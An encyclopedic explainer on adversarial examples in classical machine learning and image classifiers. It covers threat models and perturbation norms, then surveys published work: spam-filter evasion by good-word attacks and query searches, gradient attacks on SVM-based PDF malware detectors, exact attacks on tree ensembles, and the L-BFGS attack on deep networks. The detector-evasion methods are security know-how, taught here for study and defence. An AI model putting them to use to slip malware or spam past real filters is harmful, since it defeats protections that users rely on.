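# Adversarial examples in image classifiers and classical machine learning

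## What is an adversarial example, and what is the attacker assumed to know?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a trained machine-learning model gives a wrong output. For example, a spammer might misspell a few words to get an email past a filter, or a researcher might shift the pixel values of a photograph until an image classifier labels a dog as an airplane, even if a person would see no difference between the two pictures. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates the earliest work to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes to an email could fool a simple spam filter while leaving the message readable. Interest grew sharply about a decade later, after Christian Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness in deep neural networks for image recognition.

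Adversarial examples matter for security, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives another reason to study them, which is to measure how badly a model can do in the worst case. Suppose a system fails on one random input in a billion. A tester who tries a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, but someone who searches for the failure on purpose may find it quickly.

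### Classifiers and their gradients

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns a score for each class. An image enters as a list of numbers, one per pixel for a grey picture and three per pixel for a color one, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. A neural network passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies it by a matrix of weights, adds constants and applies a simple nonlinear function. The raw scores that come out at the end are the logits, Z₁ to Zₘ for m classes, and the softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to 1:

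pᵢ = exp(Zᵢ) / (exp(Z₁) + … + exp(Zₘ))

Logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 become probabilities of about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The predicted label, C(x), is the class with the highest probability. A decision boundary is the set of inputs for which two classes share the highest probability, and an attack has to move the input across one.

Training also requires a measure of error, called the loss. For classifiers this is usually cross-entropy, −ln pᵧ, where y is the correct class. In the example, the loss is 0.42 if the first class is correct and 2.3 if the third is. The training algorithm computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way. It computes the gradient by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule starting at the loss and working back through the layers.

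The same calculation works for the input, because the loss depends on it as well as on the weights. For a simple score w·x, the gradient with respect to w is x, and the gradient with respect to x is w. In a deep network, backpropagation already runs back to the first layer, and one more application of the chain rule gives a gradient with one entry for each input value. The sample code in AI Village's *Gradient Attacks*, a programming tutorial, does this with a single library call, passing the image where training would pass the weights. A gradient attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to raise the loss, whereas training adjusts the weights to lower the loss on fixed data.

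### A formal definition

Let x be the original input, x′ the altered one and δ = x′ − x the perturbation. Carlini and colleagues count x′ as an adversarial example if the model misclassifies it and D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where D is a distance measure and ε is the attacker's budget. The definition assumes that changes this small do not change the true class, since otherwise the new label could be correct.

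Many papers require that the model originally classified x correctly. Others, including *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019), require only that the label change, C(x′) ≠ C(x). Under this looser rule, an attack on an image the model already misclassified can count as a success when it happens to change the label to the correct one.

The size limit is a convention of image research and does not suit every field. Someone who disguises a malicious program can change as much of it as they like, provided it still does its harm. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) accordingly sets no limit in the glossary of AI 100-2, its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, March 2025), defines an adversarial example as a modified test input that makes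 a deployed model misclassify or misbehave.

In an evasion attack, the model is already trained and deployed, and the attacker changes only the input. In a poisoning attack, the attacker interferes earlier by tampering with the training data, labels, code or model parameters. Spammers have used both against spam filters. A spammer commits evasion by disguising a message to get it past the filter, and poisoning by sending spam full of ordinary words so that the filter learns to block legitimate mail. Backdoor attacks change both the model and the input. The attacker plants a pattern during training, then adds the same pattern to an input later to trigger the error. Because these attacks rely on a tampered model, they do not count as evasion here.

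### Measuring a perturbation

Most image research measures δ with an Lp norm. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give the general formula:

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

Take a grey image of four pixels, x = (0.20, 0.50, 0.70, 0.90), and suppose the attacker changes it to (0.23, 0.50, 0.66, 0.90). The perturbation is δ = (0.03, 0, −0.04, 0), and its size under the four common measures is:

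- L0, the number of values changed: 2
- L1, the sum of the absolute changes: 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.07
- L2, the straight-line length: √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05
- L∞, the largest single change: 0.04

L∞ is the limit of the formula as p approaches infinity. The formula does not cover L0, which is not strictly a norm because doubling every change leaves the number of changed pixels the same. For color images, Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three color values differs.

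The choice of norm determines which perturbations are allowed. A second perturbation, (0.025, −0.025, −0.025, 0.025), has the same L2 length as δ, 0.05, but it moves all four pixels, so its L0 is 4, its L1 is 0.10 and its L∞ is only 0.025. A common L∞ budget for small color images is 8/255, or about 0.031, which is eight steps on the 256-step scale of an ordinary image file. The second perturbation fits within that budget and δ does not, whereas an L0 budget of two pixels allows only δ.

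L2 distances also depend on image size. Changing every value of a 32-by-32 color image by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 1.7. The same change to a 224-by-224 color image gives a distance of about 12, though a viewer would find it no more visible. An L2 budget therefore means little without the image size. Carlini and Wagner concede that none of these norms matches human perception perfectly, and other researchers have objected to the norms much more strongly.

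### The threat model

Whether a model is robust depends on what the attacker wants, knows and may change. A threat model is a statement of these assumptions. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017) divides them into the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. It is the online version of a 2013 paper in which Battista Biggio and colleagues evaded detectors of malicious PDF files. The NIST taxonomy uses the same division and adds the stage of learning at which the attack takes place.

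**Goal.** Vassilev and colleagues distinguish attacks on a system's availability, on its privacy and on its integrity, meaning the correctness of its predictions. Evasion belongs to the last group. Within it, an untargeted attack accepts any wrong label, C(x′) ≠ y, and a targeted attack seeks one chosen label, C(x′) = t. The gap between the two can be large. A model that knows a thousand categories may know both Siberian huskies and Alaskan malamutes, and Wiyatno and colleagues point out that an untargeted attack can succeed by swapping one for the other, which is easy and does little damage. Targeted results in turn depend on who picks the target, so Carlini and Wagner report a randomly chosen wrong class, the easiest one and the hardest one separately. For a malware detector with two classes the distinction vanishes, and only the error from "malicious" to "benign" is of much use to an attacker.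 (Biggio and Roli use the words differently: their "targeted" attack singles out particular inputs or users, and they call the pursuit of a chosen label "error-specific".)

Biggio and Roli divide the attacker's **knowledge** into four items: the training data, the features the model uses, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. An attacker who has all four works in the white-box setting. Other settings give the attacker progressively less access. The table combines the gray-box category from the NIST taxonomy, the division of black-box attacks from *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019), and the "no-box" category included in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025).

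| Access | What the attacker has | What the attacker can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | Architecture, parameters and any defense | Compute exact gradients |
| Gray-box | Some of these, such as the architecture without the parameters | Train a close copy and take its gradients |
| Black-box, score-based | The class scores for each input submitted | Estimate gradients from small changes in the scores |
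| Black-box, decision-based | Only the predicted label | Search for the points where the label flips |
| No-box | No access to the model at all | Attack a surrogate model and hope that the result transfers |

Even in the lower rows, the attacker knows something. Biggio and Roli observe that anyone attacking an animal classifier knows it was trained on pictures of animals and takes pixels as input. *SoK* (2024), a systematization of what attackers know, argues that the usual labels are too coarse. They sufficed when most papers studied white-box attacks, but they hide important differences between attackers who have different kinds of partial information.

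Carlini and colleagues justify assuming white-box access by Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure when everything about it except the key is public. Few attackers ever see the parameters of a commercial model, but under this principle a defender may keep a secret only if it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out by querying the model. Fresh random numbers for each input meet both conditions, but a fixed vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output. A model that withstands every white-box attack will also withstand black-box ones, while the reverse does not hold. This makes white-box access a sound assumption for judging a defense. White-box results are less informative about the danger to a particular online service, where the attacker may see only labels and pay for each one,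 and they should not replace a test under those conditions.

An attacker who can read a model's parameters cannot necessarily change them. The NIST taxonomy lists six attacker capabilities. Evasion requires control over the test input, and black-box evasion usually requires query access as well. The threat model also limits how the attacker may change the input. For images, changes must normally stay within an Lp budget and keep pixel values in their valid range, which the attacker can narrow to leave the background of a picture untouched. For malware, changes must preserve the program's function. One safe change is to insert code that never runs, which lets an attacker raise the count of some instruction but not lower it. Image research also tends to assume, often implicitly, that the attacker sets the pixel values directly.

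Limited computing power is a poor assumption to make about an attacker. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) illustrates this with two defenses that are equally robust, even though an attacker needs one second per adversarial example against one and ten seconds against the other.

### Two forms of the attacker's problem

With the threat model fixed, the attack becomes an optimization problem, and researchers pose it in two ways. The first fixes the budget and asks for the most harmful perturbation inside it:

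maximize L(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

Here L is the loss. The second fixes the outcome and asks for the smallest perturbation that produces it:

minimize ‖δ‖ₚ over all δ with C(x + δ) ≠ y

For a targeted attack, the first form minimizes the loss on the target class t, and the condition in the second becomes C(x + δ) = t.

The four-pixel image shows how they differ. Suppose a classifier computes the score s = 3x₁ − 4x₃ + 2 and answers "A" when s is negative and "B" when it is positive. The original image scores 0.6 − 2.8 + 2 = −0.2, so its label is A. The gradient of s is (3, 0, −4, 0), which has length 5, so a step along it raises the score by five times the length of the step. The smallest L2 perturbation that reaches the boundary therefore has length 0.2 / 5 = 0.04. An attacker who uses a full L2 budget of 0.05 adds (0.03, 0, −0.04, 0), the perturbation measured above, which raises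 the score to +0.05 and changes the label to B. The evenly spread perturbation of the same length fails because half of its changes are to pixels that the classifier ignores, so it raises the score by only 0.175.

In a deep network the gradient changes from point to point, and Dong and colleagues note that solving either problem exactly is usually infeasible. Attack algorithms find approximate solutions. A failed attack is weak evidence of safety because a better algorithm might have succeeded on the same image with the same budget.

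Biggio and Roli prefer the first form for security work. They argue that a real attacker would use any remaining perturbation budget to make the wrong answer as confident as possible, and that minimal perturbations support guarantees only about an average level of change. The second argument is weaker, because a tester who keeps the minimum distance for every image can count how many fall below each ε to get the success rate at every budget. Dong and colleagues draw their curves for minimal-perturbation attacks this way. But a minimal adversarial example sits right at the decision boundary, so one that fools one model may fail on another that differs only slightly.

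### Yardsticks and datasets

The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack reaches its goal within its limits. Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the model still classifies correctly when each is attacked. The two need not add up to 100%. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly and an untargeted attack flips 720 of those. Robust accuracy is then 180/1,000, or 18%. Dong and colleagues would calculate the success rate as 720/900, or 80%, because they exclude images that the model misclassified before the attack. For targeted attacks they divide by all 1,000 images, so their targeted and untargeted rates have different denominators.

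Any measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, because a stronger attack can only lower it. When a tester runs several attacks, Carlini and colleagues recommend counting an image as a failure if any of them succeeds on it, which gives a lower and therefore tighter bound than the accuracy under the single best attack. They also recommend plotting attack success against the attacker's budget, up to the point where success reaches 100%. An attacker with a large enough budget can replace the whole image, so an attack that still fails at that budget is faulty.

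For black-box attacks, the number of queries (inputs submitted to the model) also matters. Dong and colleagues treat a defense that fails after 100 steps or queries as more resistant than one that fails after 10, which seems to contradict the argument against counting the seconds an attack takes. The two do conflict for white-box attacks, where extra steps take almost no effort. But queries to someone else's service cost money and may attract attention, so their number is part of the result.

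These experiments often use three image collections. MNIST contains grey 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits in ten classes. CIFAR-10 contains color 32-by-32-pixel images of animals and vehicles, also in ten classes. ImageNet contains much larger photographs, which are sorted into 1,000 classes in the standard task. Without any attack, the ordinarily trained networks that Dong and colleagues tested correctly classified 92.6% of CIFAR-10 images and 78.0% of ImageNet images. These networks' robust accuracy cannot exceed those figures, because an attacker can always leave an image unchanged.

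## How were linear models, support vector machines and tree ensembles evaded?

### Spam filters

The standard statistical spam filter of the early 2000s was naive Bayes, which scores each word as ln(P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)) and adds up the scores. Training estimates both probabilities by counting. Words more common in spam raise the total, words more common in legitimate mail lower it, and the filter blocks any message whose total passes a threshold. The programmer Paul Graham wrote in *So Far, So Good* (2003) that the only two ways to get past such a filter were to add more good words or use fewer bad ones. Spammers were trying both, but his filter still caught over 99.7% of spam.

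Spammers had to learn which words a particular filter counted as good. At a conference in 2004, John Graham-Cumming showed how to do this by adding random words to a short spam, sending thousands of versions through one filter and recording which got through. Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, judged this too much work for a single mailbox but possibly worthwhile against a large group sharing one filter. Graham-Cumming (2004), in a mailing-list post titled *spam classification breaker*, also reported that about 40% of the uncommon words found near his email address online were purely "hammy", meaning typical of his legitimate mail. Using words found near a recipient's address worked less well than trial and error, but it required no test messages.

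Wittel and Wu added words to one short spam message. The filter SpamBayes passed 943 of 1,000 versions as legitimate when the additions were 100 common English words, but none when they were 100 random dictionary words. A second filter, CRM114, blocked every version.

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, described the contest between spammer and filter as a game with costs and payoffs. In their experiments, the spammer gains 20 points for a spam that gets through and loses 1 for each added word, so adding more than 20 words always produces a net loss. The spammer looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the filter's total below the threshold. If all words cost the same, the spammer can simply add the most legitimate-looking words first. If costs differ, the task is a version of the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, meaning that no known fast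 method solves every case. Suppose each letter costs 0.1 and the total must fall by 3. With made-up weights, "linguistics" might lower it by 3.1 at a cost of 1.1, while "syntax" and "verb" together lower it by the same amount at a cost of 1.0. Dalvi and colleagues found near-optimal solutions by rounding the weights and using dynamic programming.

The filter can respond by anticipating the spammer. For each incoming message, it adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages that an optimal spammer would have turned into this one. Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 legitimate and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. Ordinary naive Bayes missed 94 spam messages before the attack and all 481 after the spammer added words. The filter that anticipated the attack missed 93. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, ordinary naive Bayes missed 408 and the anticipating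 filter missed 164.

This recovery depends on the generous assumptions that each side knows the other's costs, and that the spammer knows the filter's weights but does not expect the filter to adapt. When the researchers ran the game for many rounds, it never stabilized. Good words became suspicious once spammers used them, so spammers dropped them, and the words became good again.

### How many queries does an attacker need?

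In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek objected that real spammers do not know the filter's weights. They asked how many queries an attacker needs if the filter returns only a label. Their attacker starts with one blocked message and one accepted message, and tries to find an accepted message as close as possible to an ideal spam.

For a linear classifier with continuous features, the attacker can recover the weights almost exactly:

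1. Change the blocked message into the accepted one, one feature at a time, until the label flips. The last feature changed must have a nonzero weight.
2. Adjust that feature by binary search until the message sits almost on the decision boundary.
3. From there, measure how far each other feature must move to flip the label. A feature that needs only a small move has a large weight.

If the cost of a change grows in proportion to its size, the lowest-cost evasion changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost. Lowd and Meek proved that an attacker who queries the classifier can get within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum cost, where ε is a chosen precision, not a perturbation budget. The number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of features and the length of the numbers involved.

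Words are harder because each is either present or absent, so the attacker cannot adjust them gradually. Deciding whether a given word can ever affect the label is NP-complete. The attacker can still find a message with at most twice the minimum number of changes, without learning the weights. Starting from the accepted message, they undo any unnecessary difference from the ideal spam and replace any two differences with one new one if the message still passes. They stop when neither step is possible. If a solution with fewer than half as many changes existed, its most useful change would lower the spam score more than the two least useful changes in the current message combined, and the search would have made that swap.

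Lowd and Meek tested the method on a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter, both trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The maximum entropy model is also linear, but it learns its weights by fitting the labels directly. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the median attack changed 23 words and took 261,000 queries against naive Bayes, and changed 10 words and took 119,000 queries against maximum entropy. Restricting the search to the 1,000 most common words cut the queries to 25,000 and 10,000, but the attacks changed a few more words. No attack changed more than 1.5 times the minimum number of words. These figures exclude the runs that failed at the first step, which were 16.3% for naive Bayes and 27.6% for maximum entropy.

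Hundreds of thousands of queries are a lot for one message, but a spammer can spread them over many messages by finding a list of good words and adding it to each one. *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, by Lowd and Meek, showed this on the same Hotmail data. The table gives the number of added words that gets half of the blocked spam through, with the number of queries needed to find them in brackets.

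| Attack | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Word lists from public texts, no queries | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Best good words found | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes in normal use, but it was easier to evade with queries because it put large weights on some words. Frequent retraining was the only effective remedy that Lowd and Meek found. Without it, the query attacks cut the amount of blocked spam by between 63% and nearly 100%. Retraining on attacked messages brought both filters back to about their original level. However, the test used attacks that the filters had been retrained on, and Lowd and Meek say they "assume (and hope!)" that retraining outpaces the search for new words.

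### Gradient attacks on support vector machines

The spam attacks exploit the fact that a linear model gives a word the same weight in every message. In a nonlinear model, the effect of a change depends on the rest of the input. The 2013 attack in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* handles this by following the gradient. Let g(x) be the classifier's score, negative for legitimate inputs and positive for malicious ones. Starting from a malicious input x⁰, the attacker solves:

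minimize g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

This is the fixed-budget form of the attacker's problem, with distance d and budget d_max. The attacker repeatedly takes a small step against the gradient, returns to the nearest permitted point if the step exceeds d_max, and stops when the score g no longer falls. An attacker who cannot see g uses the score of a surrogate model instead, an approach researchers later applied to deep networks.

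The main targets were support vector machines (SVMs). A linear SVM places a flat boundary between two classes, as far as possible from the nearest training examples. A kernel SVM can draw a curved boundary by comparing the input with training examples xᵢ through a similarity function k, called the kernel:

g(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ k(x, xᵢ) + b

The label yᵢ is +1 for a malicious example and −1 for a legitimate one. Training sets the weights αᵢ, which are zero for all but a subset of examples called support vectors. The gradients are:

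- Linear SVM, g(x) = w·x + b: ∇g = w
- Any kernel SVM: ∇g = Σ αᵢ yᵢ ∇k(x, xᵢ)
- Polynomial kernel, k = (x·xᵢ + c)ᵖ: ∇k = p(x·xᵢ + c)ᵖ⁻¹ xᵢ
- Radial basis function (RBF) kernel, k = exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²): ∇k = −2γ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²)(x − xᵢ)

With the RBF kernel, a step against the gradient moves the input away from malicious support vectors and towards legitimate ones. Nearby support vectors have the most influence, and the parameter γ controls how quickly that influence fades with distance.

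Moving away from known malware does not always bring the input closer to legitimate data. The attack can end up in a region with no training examples, where the score may be flat or a surrogate may be wrong. To avoid this, the 2013 attack adds a mimicry term:

minimize g(x) − (λ/n) Σ k((x − xᵢ)/h), summing over n legitimate examples

The sum estimates how densely legitimate examples surround x, the bandwidth h sets how far each example's influence extends, and λ sets how heavily the sum is weighted. In a demonstration on handwritten digits, the attack altered a "3" so that a linear SVM classified it as a "7". Without mimicry, the result barely resembled a 7, while with λ = 10 it looked like a mixture of the two digits.

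### Evading a PDF malware detector

The main experiment used 500 malicious and 500 legitimate PDF files, split five times into 500 for training and 500 for testing. The detectors counted how often each of about 100 structural keywords appeared in a file. Appending objects to a PDF is easy, but removing an embedded one can break the file, so the attacker could only raise keyword counts (x⁰ ≤ x). d_max was the total number of keywords added.

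Counts are whole numbers, so the attacker cannot follow the gradient exactly. Instead, the attacker changes the feature with the largest gradient entry, provided the change is allowed and improves the objective (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014, *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*).

The researchers set each detector to flag 0.5% of legitimate files as malware, then measured how much malware it missed as d_max rose from 0 to 50. Adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough to evade the linear SVM. Because its gradient is the same everywhere, the attack kept adding one keyword, usually /Linearized, until its count reached the cap of 100, and then moved to the next. Evading SVMs with an RBF kernel took more keywords. An attacker who couldn't inspect the detector did almost as well by training a surrogate on only 100 files labeled by the detector.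 This attacker knew the detector's features and model type, and drew the files from the same collection, which probably helped.

Mimicry made the attack on the linear SVM less efficient, since the direct route already worked. It helped against RBF SVMs and made a larger difference against a neural network with one hidden layer, which had looked much safer than the SVMs under the plain attack. The formula for the network's gradient explains why:

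∂g/∂xⱼ = g(1 − g) Σ wₖ δₖ(1 − δₖ) vₖⱼ

Here g is the network's output between 0 and 1, δₖ is the output of hidden unit k, and v and w are the weights into and out of that unit. If the network is 99.9% sure that a file is malicious, g(1 − g) is about 0.001. Hidden units with outputs near 0 or 1 shrink the gradient further. The score then hardly changes from one step to the next, and the attack stops. This made the network look safe, an early case of gradient masking. The mimicry term gave the attack a direction to follow even where the score was nearly flat, and the attack succeeded far more often.

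Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, found the same effect in RBF SVMs. On a toy problem, models with γ = 100 and γ = 10,000 both classified every test point correctly. The attack crossed the first model's boundary, but it slowed down or moved the wrong way against the second. On two handwritten-digit datasets and one email dataset, a small decrease in γ sharply increased the attack's success rate. Han and Rubinstein recommend a suitably large γ as a defense, but their evidence supports only the claim that a large γ keeps plain gradient descent from succeeding within 30 steps. Adversarial examples may still exist nearby, and the mimicry attack shows that a different search can cross flat regions.

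### Tree ensembles

A decision tree applies a series of tests to the input, such as whether feature 3 is below 0.5, and ends at a leaf that holds a number. Random forests and boosted trees combine the outputs of many trees. A small change to the input usually leaves every test result the same, so the output doesn't change and the gradient is zero. When a test result does change, the output jumps and has no gradient at that point.

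Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, proved that even finding an input with a chosen label is NP-complete for tree ensembles. Their proof turns a logical formula into a set of trees, one per clause, so that the sum of the trees' outputs is positive only when every clause is true. Models trained on real data may be easier to evade, and for these they expressed the search for the smallest perturbation as a mixed-integer linear program. Such a program minimizes a linear function under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to 0 or 1, and standard software can solve it exactly.

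Here is a one-tree example adapted from theirs. The tree first asks whether a < 2. If so, it asks whether a < 1 and returns −2 for yes and +1 for no. Otherwise it asks whether b < 1 and returns −1 for yes and +2 for no. The input a = 0, b = 3 gives −2, and the attacker wants an output of at least 0. The program has these parts:

- **Questions:** p₁, p₂ and p₃ equal 1 if a < 1, a < 2 and b < 1 respectively. The constraint p₁ ≤ p₂ rules out contradictory answers.
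- **Leaves:** l₁ to l₄ indicate which leaf is active. They sum to 1, and further constraints tie them to the answers, such as l₁ + l₂ = p₂.
- **Wrong label:** −2l₁ + l₂ − l₃ + 2l₄ ≥ 0.
- **Cost:** the squared L2 distance is 4 − 3p₂ − p₁ + 4p₃.

The minimum-distance solution raises a to 1, which is a distance of 1 and gives an output of +1. A full ensemble adds more trees to the same program. The distance can be L0, L1, L2 or L∞.

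Kantchelian and colleagues compared seven models that told handwritten 2s from 6s, using 100 test images that all seven classified correctly. The boosted trees and the random forest had error rates of only 0.25% and 0.20%, but were the easiest to evade under all four norms. The RBF SVM appeared hardest, but this is less certain because the researchers could attack the SVM and the neural network only with approximate methods, which may miss smaller perturbations. The approximate attacks do not explain the trees' weakness, because a model built from 60 linear classifiers, which had the same 0.20% error as the forest, was harder to evade under attacks as exact as those on the trees.

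Exact solutions can take a long time, so the researchers also built a fast attack for L0. It repeatedly changes whichever single feature moves the total furthest towards the wrong label. To find that feature, it goes through each tree once and skips every branch that would require changing two or more features. The attack was fast enough to use during training, in a method the researchers called adversarial boosting. In each of 1,000 rounds of boosting, they attacked all 11,876 training images, changing up to 28 pixels in each, and added the results to the training data with their correct labels. The new model, which used deeper trees, had an error rate of 0.20% and was harder to evade on L0 than even the RBF SVM. On L1, L2 and L∞, it was easier to evade than the original boosted trees.

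The losses are better established than the gain, because the exact solver could not finish on the hardened model within a day. The researchers instead reported the best perturbations it found in an hour, which may be larger than needed to evade the model.

### What carries over to malware detectors

The figure of 5 to 10 keywords applies to a linear model with about 100 features and 500 training files. Evading a current malware detector with other features could take far more changes or different ones. The same weakness exists wherever harmless content makes a detector less likely to flag a file, since an attacker can add such content without changing the malicious code. The exact tree attack could also be adapted to malware. Kantchelian and colleagues tested it only on digits, but an add-only rule is easy to include in their program by fixing the answer to "is the count below t?" at no for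 every threshold t up to the current count.

All these attacks change a list of features, and the attacker still needs to produce a working file with those features. This is simple for keyword counts, because inserting a comment raises the comment count by one. The 2013 paper acknowledges that other features, such as counts of short overlapping sequences, are hard to turn back into a file. Someone attacking a commercial malware detector also has to solve that problem.

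## What did the first experiments on deep image classifiers find?

An attacker can change an image classifier's inputs directly, without rebuilding a file, because the inputs are pixel values and any list of valid pixel values is an image. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) used this freedom to search for the smallest change that would make a deep network mislabel an image.

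Szegedy and colleagues found a misclassified image very close to every image they tried, on every network they studied. This contradicted a common assumption that the correct class would keep its high probability everywhere within some small radius of a training image. Deep networks can recognize an object from a new viewpoint, even when the new photograph differs from every training image in most of its pixels. People who admired this ability took for granted that a network would also handle the easier case of a training image with a tiny change.

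### The L-BFGS attack

For an image x with m pixel values and a chosen wrong label l, the attacker's problem is:

minimize ‖δ‖₂ subject to C(x + δ) = l and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

This is the smallest-perturbation form of a targeted attack. The second condition, called a box constraint, keeps every pixel value in its valid range. The first is hard to handle because a label jumps from one class to another and has no useful gradient. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced it with a penalty:

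minimize c‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, l) subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

The loss falls as the network becomes more confident in l, and a larger constant c penalizes large perturbations more heavily. They solved this with L-BFGS, an optimization method that uses recent gradients to estimate how the function curves and choose its steps, and repeated the calculation for different values of c. The paper describes searching for the smallest c that produces the label l. This looks like a mistake, because raising c shrinks the perturbation, so the closest adversarial example comes from the largest c that still works. The method would be exact if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point), but a neural network's loss is not, so even smaller perturbations may exist.

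Szegedy and colleagues measured distortion as √(Σδᵢ²/n), the L2 length divided by the square root of the number of pixel values, which allows comparisons between images of different sizes. Their best-known pictures come from AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier from 2012. They chose the examples at random, and after the attack AlexNet labeled every picture shown an ostrich. The average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065, less than two steps on the 256-step scale of an image file.

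On MNIST, adversarial perturbations of about 0.06 caused every digit to be misclassified. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, about 16 times larger, made the digits barely readable to a person, yet 51% were still classified correctly. The loss of accuracy therefore depended much more on the direction of the change than on its size.

### Do the same images fool other networks?

The MNIST experiments used six models. Three were linear classifiers with different amounts of weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. Two were networks with two hidden layers, with 100 units per layer in one network and 200 in the other. The sixth was a classifier on top of an autoencoder layer, which had learned to reconstruct its input. Szegedy and colleagues altered the training images to fool one model, then tested the other five on them. Each row of the table shows one set of altered images,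 and each column shows the percentage that one model misclassified.

| Images altered to fool | Distortion | Linear, weak decay | Linear, medium | Linear, strong | 100-100 | 200-200 | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model (clean) | 0 | 6.7 | 10 | 21.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Linear, weak decay | 0.062 | 100 | 11.7 | 22.7 | 2 | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| Linear, medium | 0.10 | 87.1 | 100 | 35.2 | 35.9 | 27.3 | 9.8 |
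| Linear, strong | 0.14 | 71.9 | 76.2 | 100 | 48.1 | 47 | 34.4 |
| 100-100 | 0.058 | 28.9 | 13.7 | 21.1 | 100 | 6.6 | 2 |
| 200-200 | 0.065 | 38.2 | 14 | 23.8 | 20.3 | 100 | 2.7 |
| Autoencoder | 0.086 | 23.4 | 16 | 24.8 | 9.4 | 6.6 | 100 |

These error rates mean little unless compared with each model's error on clean images. Images made for the 100-100 network gave the strongly decayed linear model an error of 21.1%, but that model already misclassified 21.2% of clean images, so nothing transferred. The weakly decayed linear model's images raised the medium one's error only from 10% to 11.7%. The rate between the two hidden-layer networks was 20.3% in one direction and 6.6% in the other. Images made for the linear models with more decay produced the highest rates and also had the largest perturbations. Size alone does not explain those rates, since Gaussian noise of 0.3, twice as large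 as any perturbation in the table, gave the two hidden-layer networks errors of only 5% and 4.3%. The paper's summary that a "relatively large fraction" of the examples fool other networks fits only some pairs.

Szegedy and colleagues then split the 60,000 training digits into two halves and trained networks on each. Each network misclassified about 2% of clean test digits. Test digits altered to fool a network trained on the first half raised the error of an identically built network trained on the second half to only 5.9%. These minimal perturbations had stopped right at the first network's decision boundary. When the researchers enlarged them from about 0.06 to 0.1, the error rose to 43%, while random noise of that size produced 2.7%. Szegedy and colleagues were most surprised that any of these examples fooled a network with different training data, and explaining this became a research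 topic of its own.

### Pockets and early doubts

Szegedy and colleagues asked how a network could classify test images well and still misclassify nearly identical ones. They suggested that adversarial examples might lie in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling rarely hits but that exist near almost every image. They compared these examples to the rational numbers, which can be found arbitrarily close to any point on the number line, although a randomly chosen point is almost never rational. They said they did not know how often adversarial examples occur.

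They also calculated an upper bound on how much each of AlexNet's eight layers with weights can magnify a perturbation. The bounds range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000. A small product would guarantee that no adversarial example exists within some distance of an image, but a large one doesn't show that adversarial examples exist, because actual perturbations may be magnified less.

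The statistician Cosma Shalizi presented the paper to a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University in November 2014. In *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers*, Shalizi calls the stretching argument unpersuasive, partly because it bounds the behavior of the whole function, while the puzzle concerns small neighborhoods. Shalizi guessed that even ten million training images leave large gaps around every point. Training rewards correct answers at the points but not continuity in the gaps, so on this account the network is doing what it was trained to do. Shalizi also asked whether a support vector machine, or any method with very many input features, would fail in the same way.

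Models without deep architectures could also be fooled. Biggio and colleagues had evaded support vector machines in 2013, and the linear models in the table above have no hidden layers. With weak weight decay, the linear model was about as easy to fool as the deeper networks. Strong weight decay raised the necessary distortion to 0.14, but the model then misclassified 20% of clean test digits. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that adversarial examples were caused mainly by near-linear behavior rather than extreme nonlinearity.

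*Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (2015) points out that adversarial images would be much less worrying if they occupied isolated points or very thin pockets rather than large connected regions, and notes that newer work supported the existence of large regions. *Multi-attacks* (2023) roughly estimates that every image is surrounded by about 10¹⁰⁰ distinct high-confidence regions. The estimate rests on a simple theory and on the finding that one perturbation can make a classifier assign more than 100 images to separately chosen labels.

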